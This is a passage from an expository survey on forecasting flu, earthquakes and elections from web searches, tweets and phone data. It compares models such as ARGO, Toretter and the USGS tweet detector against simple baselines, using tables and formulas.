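| Separately weighted searches (Santillana and colleagues) | 1.05 | 0.72 | 1.01 | 2.21 | 1.03 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
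| Google Flu Trends | 1.83 | 0.78 | 1.26 | 3.28 | 5.03 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Over the whole period, the average error was 0.20 percentage points for repeating last week's figure, 0.37 for Google Flu Trends, 0.19 for the model using only past influenza-like illness (ILI) data, and 0.13 for ARGO. ARGO's error was 65% lower than that of Google Flu Trends and 30% lower than that of the ILI-only model.

The 30% improvement probably overstates what the searches contributed. ARGO used a full year of past ILI data, while the model without searches used three weeks, so some of the improvement may come from seasonal patterns in the longer record. The comparison does not include a version of ARGO without search terms, which would have shown how much the searches added.

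Adding Google Flu Trends to the three-week model is a cleaner test, and it reduced the error by only 4% overall. It reduced the error by 27% during the 2009 pandemic, though Google had fitted its revised model to some of those weeks, and by 22% in 2010–11. In 2011–12, when Google's estimates were far too high, it raised the error by 38%. Earlier studies may have disagreed about whether Google's estimates helped because they covered different years.

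The best argument for combining the sources is that a model using both had about a third less error than simply repeating last week's figure. Models using only one source did not come close to that improvement. The search-only model, by Santillana and colleagues, weighted each search term separately, and it did slightly worse than repeating last week's figure when Yang and colleagues refitted it on the same two-year window. A model using only the past three weeks of data on influenza-like illness did slightly better than repeating last week's figure.

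Correlation would have hidden most of this. Repeating last week's figure had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual figure, higher than the 0.88 for Google Flu Trends. Yang and colleagues also calculated the correlation between estimated and actual *changes* from one week to the next. It was 0.44 for repeating last week's figure, 0.39 for the model using only past ILI figures, 0.71 for Google Flu Trends and 0.76 for ARGO. Past figures indicate the level of flu well, and searches add information about how that level is changing.

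ARGO's errors barely changed when Yang and colleagues replaced the final CDC figures with those available at the time. They also downloaded the search data on 25 different days in April 2015, and ARGO's estimates were about three times as stable across downloads as those of the earlier search model.

Several later models build on ARGO. Djorno and colleagues describe ARGO2, a 2019 model by Ning, Yang and Kou, which combines national and regional estimates and uses flu activity in one region to help predict flu in another. In 2024, Ning and colleagues sorted related search terms into groups and had the model keep or drop whole groups. This makes the choice of terms less erratic, but it can also discard a useful term because the others in its group predict poorly. In 2019, Google closed Google Correlate, the tool that supplied ARGO's search terms, so anyone building such a model now has to find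 terms another way.

### Repeating the latest official figure

The rule in the table's comparison needs no search data or training, yet its error over six years was just over half that of Google Flu Trends. It is most accurate when there is little flu. Its average error was 0.14 percentage points in the mild 2011–12 season, against 0.43 in the 2009 pandemic. A search model therefore has little room to improve on the rule in a mild season, and a news story can easily make the model less accurate than the rule.

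Many recent flu models have failed to beat this kind of rule. The CDC has run a flu forecasting contest called FluSight almost every year since 2013, and now asks teams to predict weekly hospital admissions. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* that 6 of 23 models beat the simple baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 did in the second. The models used many methods and kinds of data, so these results do not measure the value of search data.

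### Correcting Google's estimates with official figures

Kandula and Shaman also tested whether their corrected version of Google's estimates would have improved forecasts between 2010 and 2015. At the end of each week, the newest official figure was for the week before, but Google's estimate covered the week just ended. To correct that estimate, they fed the last three official figures and the last four Google estimates into a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

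They then made two sets of forecasts with ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own past values and past errors. One set used official figures alone, and the other added the corrected Google estimate as if it were one more week of official data. For the season in progress, both used the CDC's first figures, as a forecaster at the time would have had to. The table gives the mean squared error for the country and its ten health regions together.

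| Weeks after the latest official figure | Official figures only | With corrected Google estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.327 | 0.294 | −10% |
| 2 | 0.611 | 0.459 | −25% |
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.700 | −23% |
| 4 | 1.199 | 0.968 | −19% |

Using the search data reduced the squared error by 20% on average, or about 11% after taking the square root. This gain is smaller than ARGO's, but the comparison is cleaner because the two sets of forecasts differ only in the Google estimate.

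The table also gives a rough idea of how much official data the searches could replace. If the corrected estimate were as good as an official count, a week 2 forecast with searches should be about as accurate as a week 1 forecast without them, which had an error of 0.327. The week 2 forecast with searches had an error of 0.459, roughly halfway between the errors for weeks 1 and 2 without searches, so the searches replaced about half a week of official data. The same calculation gives about 70% of a week for the week 3 forecast and 80% for week 4.

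The correction was essential because forecasts using uncorrected Google estimates were almost always worse than those using official figures alone, owing to the large errors of 2012–13. Even without that season, the uncorrected estimates gave no clear advantage. An 11% reduction in error is consistent with a 2019 paper by Osthus and colleagues, also cited by Kandula and Shaman, which concludes in its title that internet-based nowcasts can help even a good flu model, "but those benefits are limited".

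### A COVID-19 test with corrected data

A flaw in the test can easily produce gains this small. A COVID-19 study from Google is a good example, although it did not test search data. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Aygün and colleagues used language models to write forecasting programs and improve them automatically. They tried the system on US COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season, choosing a model for each forecasting period based on its performance over the previous six weeks.

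The forecasts covered 52 states and territories, up to three weeks ahead. Aygün and colleagues scored them with the weighted interval score, which is lower, and so better, when the forecast ranges are narrow and contain the true value. The forecasts averaged 25.9, an 11% improvement on the 29.1 of the CDC's ensemble, which combines forecasts from many teams.

Hospitals send in some reports late, so the CDC revises its counts for weeks. The teams in the CDC's ensemble had to use the first counts, while Google's retrospective test used the revised ones. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) groups the forecasts by how much the CDC later revised the most recent count.

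| Later change in the latest count | Share of forecasts | Google's score relative to the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Google's score was 31% better where the count changed by more than a quarter, but Google had no advantage where the count hardly changed. Nine of the 1,430 forecasts accounted for a fifth of the total improvement. This pattern fits well with Bracher and Funk's conclusion that practically all of the gain came from information nobody had at the time. Matching the ensemble was still a respectable result.

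Testing with revised official counts can make searches look less useful than they would have been in practice. If the models with and without searches both use corrected counts, the one without searches has better data than it would have had at the time, which leaves less for searches to add. Velichko and Mahmoud's test may have understated the value of smell-loss searches for this reason.

### The 2025–26 flu season

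Google entered a revised version of its system in the CDC's forecasting contests for 2025–26. This time it had to submit its forecasts before anyone knew the outcome, so it could not benefit from later corrections.

The 2025-2026 flu season was moderate, with national hospital admissions peaking at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December 2025. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) compared 39 models with a baseline that repeats the previous week's admissions, and only 12 consistently beat it in every jurisdiction. The CDC's own ensemble was one of the 12 and came seventh overall. Google's model came first, as Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* on the day the CDC published its evaluation.

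There is no evidence that Google won by using its own search data. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) presents the system behind the forecasts. The "search" in the title is a search through possible computer programs. A language model writes forecasting programs, and the system scores them and develops the promising ones further. Bracher and Funk, who don't mention search volumes, explain that the new version combines several of these programs instead of selecting one, and that it led the rankings for all three diseases it covered.

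Even if the model did use searches, its rank would not show how much they helped. That would require comparing it with an otherwise identical version without searches, as Djorno and colleagues did with their own model of flu admissions. In their test, uncleaned search data improved the forecasts in only four places, so adding search data does not always improve a forecast.

Forecasting models also differ in many ways besides the data they use. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no type of model was consistently best, and that ensembles did better overall. Search data could therefore be useful in an ensemble even if the model that uses them is not the best on its own.

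### When searches add most

The theory behind ARGO implies a simple formula for how much weight searches deserve. Suppose past counts give a forecast $f$ with a typical error of $\sigma_f$, and searches give an estimate $s$ with a typical error of $\sigma_s$. If both are right on average and their errors are independent, the best combination and its typical error are

$$\hat{y} = \frac{f/\sigma_f^2 + s/\sigma_s^2}{1/\sigma_f^2 + 1/\sigma_s^2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_f^2 + 1/\sigma_s^2}}$$

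The next table uses invented numbers. The search-based estimate has a typical error of 1 percentage point in every row, and only the accuracy of the official forecast changes.

| Error of official forecast | Weight on searches | Error of combination | Gain from searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 20% | 0.45 points | 11% |
| 1 point | 50% | 0.71 points | 29% |
| 2 points | 80% | 0.89 points | 55% |

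The same search data is five times as useful in the last row as in the first. Its usefulness depends as much on how weak the official data is as on its own accuracy.

Long reporting delays are one such weakness. In Kandula and Shaman's forecasts from official data alone, the root mean squared error rose from about 0.6 percentage points one week after the latest figure to about 1.1 four weeks after it. A country that publishes its counts a month late would start from the larger error. The CDC released its ILI figures six days after the end of each week, so in most of the tests in this section, searches had to make up for only a short delay. Even with that short delay, the flu model in *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* used Google Flu Trends as a stand-in for recent weeks when the CDC's figures were missing or likely to change.

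Searches also tend to improve forecasts more where the first official counts are unreliable. In Region 9, which includes California, the CDC's first figures were by far the least accurate of any region, with about the same squared error as Google's raw estimates. Adding searches there reduced the squared error of forecasts by 47%. Region 5, around the Great Lakes, had the most accurate first figures, and adding searches raised the error by 11%, though that difference was not statistically significant. Regions between these extremes follow the pattern only loosely. Region 4, in the southeast, also had accurate first figures, but searches reduced the error by 29%. Region 10, in the northwest, had fairly poor first figures, but searches did not reduce the error.

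Places with sparse disease surveillance, where search data should help even more, often have few searches as well. Kandula and Shaman found that Google's estimates tended to be less accurate in states with small populations, probably because many search terms there fell below Google's privacy threshold. Djorno and colleagues warn that cleaning cannot fully repair data from places where few people use the internet. Researchers also need some official counts to learn how searches relate to illness. Search data is therefore most promising in places with many internet users and official counts that are reliable but late.

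Models that rely only on official counts do worst at turning points, because they tend to continue the recent trend. In 2025–26, the 95% prediction ranges of the CDC's ensemble missed both the rise in admissions in late December and the fall in mid-January. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports a similar problem, with many models predicting too flat a curve and too early a turn. For example, models predicted that hospital admissions for severe respiratory infections would turn in late January, but admissions did not turn until mid-February.

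Searches could help at such moments, since they respond within days. But frightening news also tends to arrive then, making searches least reliable when forecasters most need them. When the 2009 pandemic reached the United States, ARGO's first estimate was too low because of past ILI, and the model shifted weight to searches the following week. At the height of the 2012–13 season, a surge of searches pushed its estimates too high, and it shifted weight back to past ILI. Its estimate of the peak's timing was off by one week, while that of Google Flu Trends was off by about four.

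## Detecting earthquakes from posts and web traffic

Earthquakes are probably the easiest real-world event to detect from online activity. An earthquake begins at a precise second, thousands of people feel it at almost the same time, and many of them post a message or look for information within a minute. No newspaper has published anything by then, so hardly any of these first reactions are prompted by news coverage. Seismometers provide the ground truth within minutes, including whether there was an earthquake at all. Flu, by contrast, spreads over weeks, and official figures for it arrive late.

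### Treating tweets as sensor readings

*Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users* (Sakaki, Okazaki and Matsuo, 2010) describes Toretter, a system that began monitoring Japanese tweets in August 2009. Every three seconds, it searched for new tweets containing the words for "earthquake" or "shaking". It then classified each tweet as a report or not, checked whether there were enough reports to raise an alarm, and estimated where the earthquake was.

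Identifying tweets that report an earthquake happening now is difficult because people also tweet about earthquake conferences, yesterday's earthquake and shaking hands. Sakaki and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples to separate two classes. Among tweets containing "earthquake", it found 88% of the real reports (its recall), and 64% of the tweets it accepted were real reports (its precision). It did just as well using only the tweet's length and the position of the keyword, perhaps because startled people write very short tweets.

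About 35% of accepted tweets were therefore wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that $n$ accepted tweets are all wrong is $p_f^n$, with $p_f = 0.35$. Sakaki and colleagues also assumed that reports tail off exponentially, so that $n_0$ reports in the first time step lead to $n_0 e^{-\lambda t}$ reports $t$ steps later. Adding these up gives the estimated probability that an earthquake has occurred:

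$$p_{\text{occur}}(t) = 1 - p_f^{\,n_0 (1 - e^{-\lambda (t+1)})/(1 - e^{-\lambda})}$$

Past earthquakes gave an average $\lambda$ of 0.34. Toretter raised an alarm when the probability exceeded 95%.

| Reports in first step ($n_0$) | $t = 0$ | $t = 1$ | $t = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 83% | 90% |
| 2 | 88% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |

Toretter can raise an alarm from three simultaneous reports. One small earthquake under the sea between Kyushu and Shikoku drew only three tweets in ten minutes, but Toretter still sent an email 34 seconds after the earthquake began.

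The formula underestimates the chance of a false alarm. It implies that after 20 accepted tweets, the chance that there was no earthquake is less than one in a billion. But the 35% comes from a set of tweets that included many real reports, and in an hour without an earthquake, every accepted tweet is an error. The errors also may not be independent. Sakaki and colleagues found that users rarely repeated what they had read from others about earthquakes, though they often did so about a new Nintendo game. Even without repeating each other, people can make the same mistake, for example when they all hear the same loud bang.

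The next table shows how many earthquakes Toretter detected in two months. The Japanese intensity scale measures the strength of shaking at a given place, and at level 3 most people indoors notice it.

| Highest intensity | Earthquakes | Detected | Detected promptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 78 | 70 (90%) | 53 (68%) |
| 3 or more | 25 | 24 (96%) | 20 (80%) |
| 4 or more | 3 | 3 (100%) | 3 (100%) |

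Subtracting the rows shows that Toretter found 46 (87%) of the 53 earthquakes that reached only level 2, which is high recall for a system with no instruments. Its precision is unknown because Sakaki and colleagues do not report how many false alarms it sent.

For ten earthquakes in August and September 2009, the emails went out 19 to 95 seconds after the earthquake began, with a median of 31 seconds. Sakaki and colleagues compare this with official announcements on television, which took six minutes on average. But Japan's meteorological agency had been running an early warning service since 2007, which uses seismometers to send alerts before the strongest shaking arrives. Earthquake waves travel at 3 to 7 km per second, so in 31 seconds they cover roughly 90 to 220 km. None of the ten earthquakes was stronger than magnitude 4.5, so people that far away would have been in little danger.

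Toretter was much worse at locating earthquakes. It used the phone's GPS position if the tweet included one and otherwise the home town in the user's profile. The best method was a particle filter, which scatters many candidate locations over the map, gives more weight to those close to incoming tweets, and repeats this until the candidates settle. Over 25 earthquakes, its average error was 3.0 degrees of latitude and longitude, or very roughly 300 km. Averaging the tweets' positions gave an error of 3.6 degrees. Errors were largest for earthquakes at sea and in thinly populated areas.

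### Short-term and long-term averages

The US Geological Survey (USGS), which monitors earthquakes worldwide, tried a simpler method that did not require a trained classifier. Earle, Bowden and Guy (2011), in *Twitter earthquake detection*, counted tweets containing "earthquake" or its equivalent in a few other languages. They left out tweets with web links, replies and retweets, since these often come from people discussing an earthquake that they did not feel. They then borrowed a method that seismologists use to spot waves in a noisy recording:

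$$C(t) = \frac{\text{STA}}{m \times \text{LTA} + b}$$

STA is the short-term average, the number of tweets per minute over the last minute. LTA is the long-term average over the 60 minutes before that. The detector triggers when $C(t)$ exceeds 1, and the constants $m$ and $b$ set its sensitivity.

With the medium setting, $m = 4$ and $b = 10$, the detector triggers at more than 10 tweets per minute after an hour of silence. If people have been posting 50 tweets per minute about an earlier earthquake, the threshold rises to 210. The higher threshold prevents false alarms from continuing chatter, but it also makes aftershocks harder to detect.

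The one-minute window also helps separate witnesses from people reacting to news. After two earthquakes in Indonesia, tweets from the affected area rose sharply and the detector triggered within two minutes. After one near Samoa, tweets rose more slowly as news reports spread, and the detector did not trigger. Earle and colleagues wanted this result, since there is no point in detecting an earthquake that the media have already reported. But the detector still missed an earthquake, because nobody in Samoa tweeted about it straight away.

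Researchers tested three settings on tweets from August to November 2009. They called an earthquake "possible" if the tweets described it convincingly but no seismic catalogue listed it.

| Setting | Confirmed earthquakes | Possible earthquakes | False triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive ($m = 2$, $b = 5$) | 61 | 10 | 75 |
| Medium ($m = 4$, $b = 10$) | 48 | 3 | 2 |
| Cautious ($m = 19$, $b = 9$) | 18 | 1 | 0 |

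The sensitive setting detects 13 more confirmed earthquakes than the medium setting but produces 73 more false triggers. The medium setting looks far better, with only two false triggers, but Earle and colleagues chose it using the same tweets on which they tested it, so it would probably produce more false triggers on new tweets.

Both of those false triggers came from California. One was an earthquake drill with many participants. The other was the sonic boom of a returning space shuttle, which led people to tweet that it was *not* an earthquake. In each case, many people wrote "earthquake" at the same moment for the same reason, and Sakaki and colleagues' formula does not account for this kind of shared error.

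About 75% of the detections came within two minutes of the earthquake. The USGS took as little as two minutes to publish a location and magnitude in regions with many seismometers, and up to 20 minutes in regions with few.

### Why 48 out of 5,175 can be useful

The USGS catalogue lists 5,175 earthquakes for the same period, so the medium setting detected less than 1% of them. *A framework for detecting unfolding emergencies using humans as sensors*, which presents a rival system, cites this as a sign of poor performance and attributes it to the simple filters and averages. Better filters might well have helped, but no analysis of tweets could have found most of the missed earthquakes, because they were too small to feel or happened far from where people live.

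A fairer test would count only earthquakes that Twitter users felt. Earle and colleagues do not give that number, but it must be higher than 48, because more earthquakes than that drew responses on the USGS's own website for witnesses. However, 11 of the 48 drew no responses there, so tweets gave the USGS some information it would not otherwise have received.

The detected earthquakes were mostly ones that mattered to people. They happened near cities, and their median magnitude was 4.6. At an agency that already has seismometers, an early sign that many people have felt something can help staff decide whether to examine the data more closely or call in colleagues. When the magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the USGS first detected it with instruments after 3.8 minutes and did not yet have a magnitude. By then, people were tweeting about it from across Honshu, Japan's main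 island, which indicated that the earthquake was very large.

### Combining web traffic with seismometers

The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre (EMSC) has an advantage over researchers who rely on Twitter, because people who feel an earthquake come to its website. According to EMSC (2021), it has monitored its website traffic for signs of earthquakes since 2006, and launches of its phone app, LastQuake, since 2016. It also receives alerts from the USGS's tweet detector. Even small earthquakes can produce a visible jump in traffic, as Bossu, Fallou and colleagues show for a magnitude 3.1 earthquake in North Macedonia.

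*Accurate Locations of Felt Earthquakes Using Crowdsource Detections* (Bondár, Steed and colleagues, 2020) explains how the detection works. For each country, the EMSC compares the latest number of website visits or app launches per minute with the average of the past half hour. It leaves out anyone it has already seen in the last 30 minutes, such as seismologists who keep the page open. The tweet detector searches tweets of fewer than seven words for "earthquake" in 59 languages.

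A surge in traffic gives the EMSC only a rough location for an earthquake. About 80% of app users share their phone's position, but the EMSC has to guess where website visitors are from their internet addresses, which often point to the nearest big city. When a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck central Italy in August 2016, the location based on website traffic was about 450 km off.

The EMSC therefore uses the surge only as a starting point. The program CsLoc looks for stations that recorded seismic waves at times consistent with an earthquake at roughly that place and time. It calculates a location from these readings, uses that location to select better readings, and repeats this as more data arrive. In the Italian case, the location was already close to the final one after the first repetition.

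In 2019, Steed and colleagues published a test of CsLoc on 2,590 archived detections from 2016 and 2017. About 14% of the detections (370) had no known seismic cause, and CsLoc calculated a location for only four of those. It produced half of its successful locations within 103 seconds of the earthquake and 90% within three minutes. For earthquakes that all the systems located, its median time was 76 seconds shorter than that of GEOFON, a global seismic monitoring programme, and 271 seconds shorter than that of the EMSC's usual service.

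Most of that time saving comes from needing less evidence. GEOFON normally waits for 30 wave readings before it automatically publishes a location, because noise at a few stations can cause a false detection. It had often registered an earthquake internally well before publishing it. In Bayesian terms, a surge in visits raises the prior probability of an earthquake, so fewer seismic readings are needed to confirm one.

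MIT Technology Review's report that combining the data raised accuracy from 85% to 97% appears to compare two different measures. The 85% is the share of surges with a known seismic cause, while the 97% matches the share of CsLoc's published locations that were within 100 km of the EMSC's final ones. CsLoc produced a publishable location for only 735 of the 1,536 earthquakes in the test. Nearly all the failures were in places with few seismic stations, where a faster service would have been most useful.

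Bondár and colleagues later set new rules for deciding when a location was good enough to publish, and tested them on detections from late 2019 that they had not used to choose the rules. They included only detections for which CsLoc had calculated a location. They aimed for 95% of published locations to be within 50 km of the EMSC's final location.

| Source of detection | Detections | Good enough to publish | Median error | 95% of errors below |
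|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | 123 | 60% | 7.5 km | 42 km |
| App launches | 97 | 56% | 8.7 km | 38 km |
| Tweets | 68 | 37% | 8.5 km | 51 km |

Once seismic data have corrected the location, the source of the first signal makes little difference. The share may be lower for tweets because more of the earthquakes they detected were far from seismic stations. The rules apply to the seismic readings, so the lower share does not necessarily mean that tweets are worse at detecting earthquakes.

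USGS's *Crowd-Sourced Earthquake Detections Integrated into Seismic Processing* found that in 95% of cases, tweets or EMSC web traffic revealed a felt earthquake before there were enough seismic data to detect it.

### Mapping where people felt the shaking

Search queries can also show how far the shaking reached. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Learning of Earthquake Felt Area and Intensity Distribution*, used Baidu searches containing the Chinese word for "earthquake", with the time and GPS coordinates of each search. People made more than a million such searches on average in the first three minutes after an earthquake.

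A plain map of these searches mostly shows where the big cities are. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to weight each search by features such as its timing and the population nearby, so that the weighted centre of the searches fell as close as possible to the known epicentres of past earthquakes. For example, a search made in a thinly populated area immediately after an earthquake is more likely to come from someone who felt the shaking.

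The first five minutes of searches were enough to draw a map for 51 of 58 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more. Six of the seven failures were in sparsely populated parts of Tibet. The seventh earthquake was 580 km underground, and the lack of searches correctly reflected that people living above it felt no obvious shaking.

Of the 14 search-based maps compared with official maps from field surveys, most overlapped well. The two clear failures were in Xinjiang, in China's far west, where the searches came from towns a long way from the epicentre. Speed is the main benefit, since an official map of the 2014 Ludian earthquake took about four days. But the method starts from an earthquake that seismologists have already identified, and it needs the location of individual searches, which the public Google Trends index does not provide.

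### Phones that feel the shaking themselves

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system detects earthquakes with phones' accelerometers, the motion sensors also used to rotate the screen, so it does not depend on anyone reacting. A phone lying still can detect an earthquake's first, faster wave, and then sends Google a signal with the phone's approximate location (Stogaitis, 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*). If many phones in an area do this together, the system estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude and warns people before the slower, more damaging wave reaches them.

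*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years and that Google delivered alerts in 98 countries. The USGS found far fewer earthquakes, 48, in several months of tweets, but that was more than a decade earlier, when phones were much less common.

A system based on posts can hardly match the speed of Android's earthquake alerts, because people need time to notice the shaking, pick up a phone and type. The first Android alert came 18.3 seconds after the start of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the Philippines in November 2023, and 8.0 seconds after the start of a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Türkiye in April 2025. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who felt weak shaking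 in the Turkish earthquake had a median warning time of 56 seconds. People near the epicentre, who needed the warning most, had less time.

Motion sensors also locate earthquakes more accurately. During the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Türkiye in February 2023, a separate phone app called EQN detected the shaking after 12.1 seconds, using signals from only 20 phones. According to *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*, the app's estimate of the epicentre was 16.7 km off. Toretter's average error was many times larger.

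Measuring the strength of an earthquake is harder, because the first seconds contain little information about how large it will become. Google reports that the median error of its first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 in three years. But Semafor's *Google harnesses Android to track earthquakes* (2025) notes that the system underestimated both large Turkish earthquakes of February 2023. This was a serious failure, because the system warns too few people when it underestimates an earthquake, and warnings could have mattered most in this disaster.

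Tweets still contain information that a motion sensor cannot supply, such as which buildings have collapsed and what people need.

### Empty areas, night and lost connections

All these methods depend on people, or at least their phones, being near the earthquake. They work poorly at sea, in deserts and in places where few people use the service. Seismometers are often scarce in the same places, so both kinds of data tend to be poor there.

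Posts can reveal earthquakes at night if the shaking is strong enough to wake people. Toretter detected earthquakes at 00:45 and 02:22, each in about half a minute. Little can be concluded from these two cases in Japan about weaker earthquakes or countries with fewer users. Night is less of a problem for detection by phone motion sensors and may even help, because more phones are lying still.

Damage to power lines and phone networks is a more dangerous problem. Android phones need a mobile or Wi-Fi connection to receive an alert, and people need one to post or search. On a map of tweets, a town that has lost its connection looks the same as one that felt nothing. If rescuers sent help only to places with many messages, they could miss the worst-hit areas.

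Events other than earthquakes can also prompt reports of shaking. In June 2024, EMSC received such reports from Corsica, Elba and the Italian coast, and they matched the sound wave of a meteorite entering the atmosphere. The witnesses' windows had shaken, but identifying the cause required instruments.

A detector built on another company's data can lose access to it. In February 2023, Twitter was about to end free automated access to its data while rescuers in Türkiye and Syria were still using tweets to find people. Fortune (2023) reported that volunteers would have to pay at least $100 a month, and that some users were lending them paid access. Twitter has charged more than $40,000 a month for research access since March 2023, according to Horizons' *Twitter now demands money from researchers for data access*. The EMSC doesn't need Twitter's data to count its own visitors and app launches.

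## Predicting elections from searches and tweets

An election forecast based on tweets or searches has to get the proportions right. If 52% of voters choose a candidate, about 52% of the tweets or searches have to point to that candidate, and a small bias can reverse the predicted result. Detecting an earthquake is easier, because a few dozen people reacting to it are enough and it hardly matters who they are.

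Election forecasts can be checked against an official count that arrives quickly and rarely changes much. But forecasters already have opinion polls before the vote, so tweets and searches can't offer the head start they offer for flu. To be useful, they would have to be cheaper than polls or make forecasts more accurate.

### The German election of 2009

*Predicting Elections with Twitter* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2010) started this line of research. The researchers collected 104,003 tweets from 13 August to 19 September 2009, eight days before Germany's federal election. Each tweet named one of the six parties in parliament or one of their prominent politicians. They treated a party's share of all party mentions as a prediction of its share of the vote.

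The mean absolute error was 1.65 percentage points, and the six parties came in the right order. The last polls before the election had slightly smaller errors. Tumasjan and colleagues concluded that the number of tweets "comes close to traditional election polls". This surprised them, because 4% of the users had written more than 40% of the messages.

Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the count with their own collection of tweets. For the same six parties and dates, they got an even smaller error of 1.51 points. Then they added the Pirate Party, a small party with many supporters online. The table gives vote shares among all seven parties. Leaving out the Pirates would raise the other parties' shares by at most 0.6 points.

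| Party | Share of votes | Share of mentions, six parties (Tumasjan and colleagues) | Share of mentions, seven parties (Jungherr and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 28.4% | 30.1% | 18.6% |
| SPD | 24.0% | 26.6% | 14.7% |
| FDP | 15.2% | 17.3% | 11.2% |
| Die Linke | 12.4% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Greens | 11.1% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| CSU | 6.8% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Pirates | 2.1% | – | 34.8% |

By this count, the Pirate Party would have won the election. The mean absolute error rises to more than 9 percentage points.

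Jungherr and colleagues also varied the dates. The error was 2.13 points when they counted up to election day and 3.34 points when they used only 17 to 19 September. This objection is weaker than the one about the Pirates, because even the worst choice of dates beat the baseline of repeating the previous election's result. Gayo-Avello (2013), in *A Meta-Analysis of State-of-the-Art Electoral Prediction From Twitter Data*, calculated that this baseline would have given an error of 3.75 points.

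Tumasjan and colleagues could answer that they counted the parties already in parliament, a rule anyone can apply in advance, but a method with that rule can never detect the rise of a new party. Jungherr and colleagues point out that if researchers instead drop the Pirates because polls give them no chance, the method depends on the polls it is supposed to rival.

In their reply, *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates* (2011), Tumasjan and colleagues maintained that their data and analyses supported their conclusions. According to Gayo-Avello's survey *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* (2012), they also said that tweets should complement polls, not replace them, and that prediction was not their main finding. Gayo-Avello calls this toning down, which is only partly fair, since the original paper had already suggested that Twitter might complement polls. To do so, however, tweets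 would have to make a poll-based forecast more accurate, and the original paper compared the two sources but did not combine them.

### Six Senate races

Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello (2011), in *How (Not) To Predict Elections*, tried the same method on six closely fought US Senate races in 2010. They also tried sentiment analysis, which uses a list of positive and negative words to judge whether a tweet is favourable. Tweets that praise a candidate and tweets that attack the opponent both count as support:

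$$\text{share}(c_1) = \frac{\text{pos}(c_1) + \text{neg}(c_2)}{\text{pos}(c_1) + \text{neg}(c_1) + \text{pos}(c_2) + \text{neg}(c_2)}$$

Here $\text{pos}(c)$ and $\text{neg}(c)$ are the numbers of positive and negative tweets about candidate $c$. The table gives the winner's share of the two-candidate vote and the share each method predicted. A predicted share below 50% means the method predicted the wrong winner.

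| Race and winner | Actual share | Tweet count | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, Brown | 52.4% | 46.1% | 53.5% |
| Colorado, Bennet | 50.9% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Nevada, Reid | 53.1% | 51.2% | 48.4% |
| California, Boxer | 54.1% | 57.9% | 47.8% |
| Kentucky, Paul | 55.7% | 95.3% | 56.9% |
| Delaware, Coons | 58.6% | 32.1% | 38.8% |

Tweet counts and sentiment each picked the winner in three of six races, no better than chance. The mean absolute error was 17.1 points for tweet counts and 7.6 for sentiment. Tweet counts picked the winner in Kentucky even though the prediction was off by almost 40 points, so hit rates alone can be misleading.

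Metaxas and colleagues propose predicting that the incumbent will win as a baseline. Incumbents who ran won 91.6% of their races in 2008 and 84.5% in 2010. Those figures cover all congressional races, most of which are not close, so they set too high a standard for these six. But three of the six, in Colorado, Nevada and California, had an incumbent, and all three incumbents won. In those three races, tweet counts correctly predicted two winners and sentiment correctly predicted one.

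Six races are too few to rule out a moderately good method. A method that is right 75% of the time would get three or fewer right about one time in six. The size of the errors is stronger evidence against tweet counts than the hit rate.

In Massachusetts, a researcher could easily have reported a false success by including tweets sent after the polls closed. Before the election, 54% of the tweets that named only one candidate named the loser, Martha Coakley. In the ten hours after the polls closed, 70% named Scott Brown, because people were talking about his victory. Over the whole collection, Brown had 53.3% of the mentions, close to his 51.9% of the vote.

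### Google Trends and candidates' names

Lui, Metaxas and Mustafaraj (2011) tested whether the candidate people searched for more on Google won in the 2008 and 2010 congressional elections. For many races, Google Trends had data for only one of the candidates, so they analysed those races separately. The table gives the share of races in which search volume correctly predicted the winner, as reported by The Journalist's Resource in *Predicting U.S. elections through search volume in Google Trends*.

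| Races | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Data for one candidate | 70% | 52% |
| Data for one candidate, highly contested | 81% | 39% |
| Data for both candidates | 43% | 40% |
| Data for both candidates, highly contested | 33% | 39% |

The 81% fell to 39% in 2010 for the same group of races (Metaxas and colleagues give 34%). In both years, the candidate with more searches lost more than half of the races for which Google had data on both candidates.

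The 70% in 2008 may have had little to do with public enthusiasm. Candidates whose names are searched too rarely for Google to show data are often unknown challengers. In those races, having any data is partly a sign of being the incumbent, which a list of incumbents would show more reliably. Searches were also far less accurate than professional polls.

### Twitter predictions against the previous result

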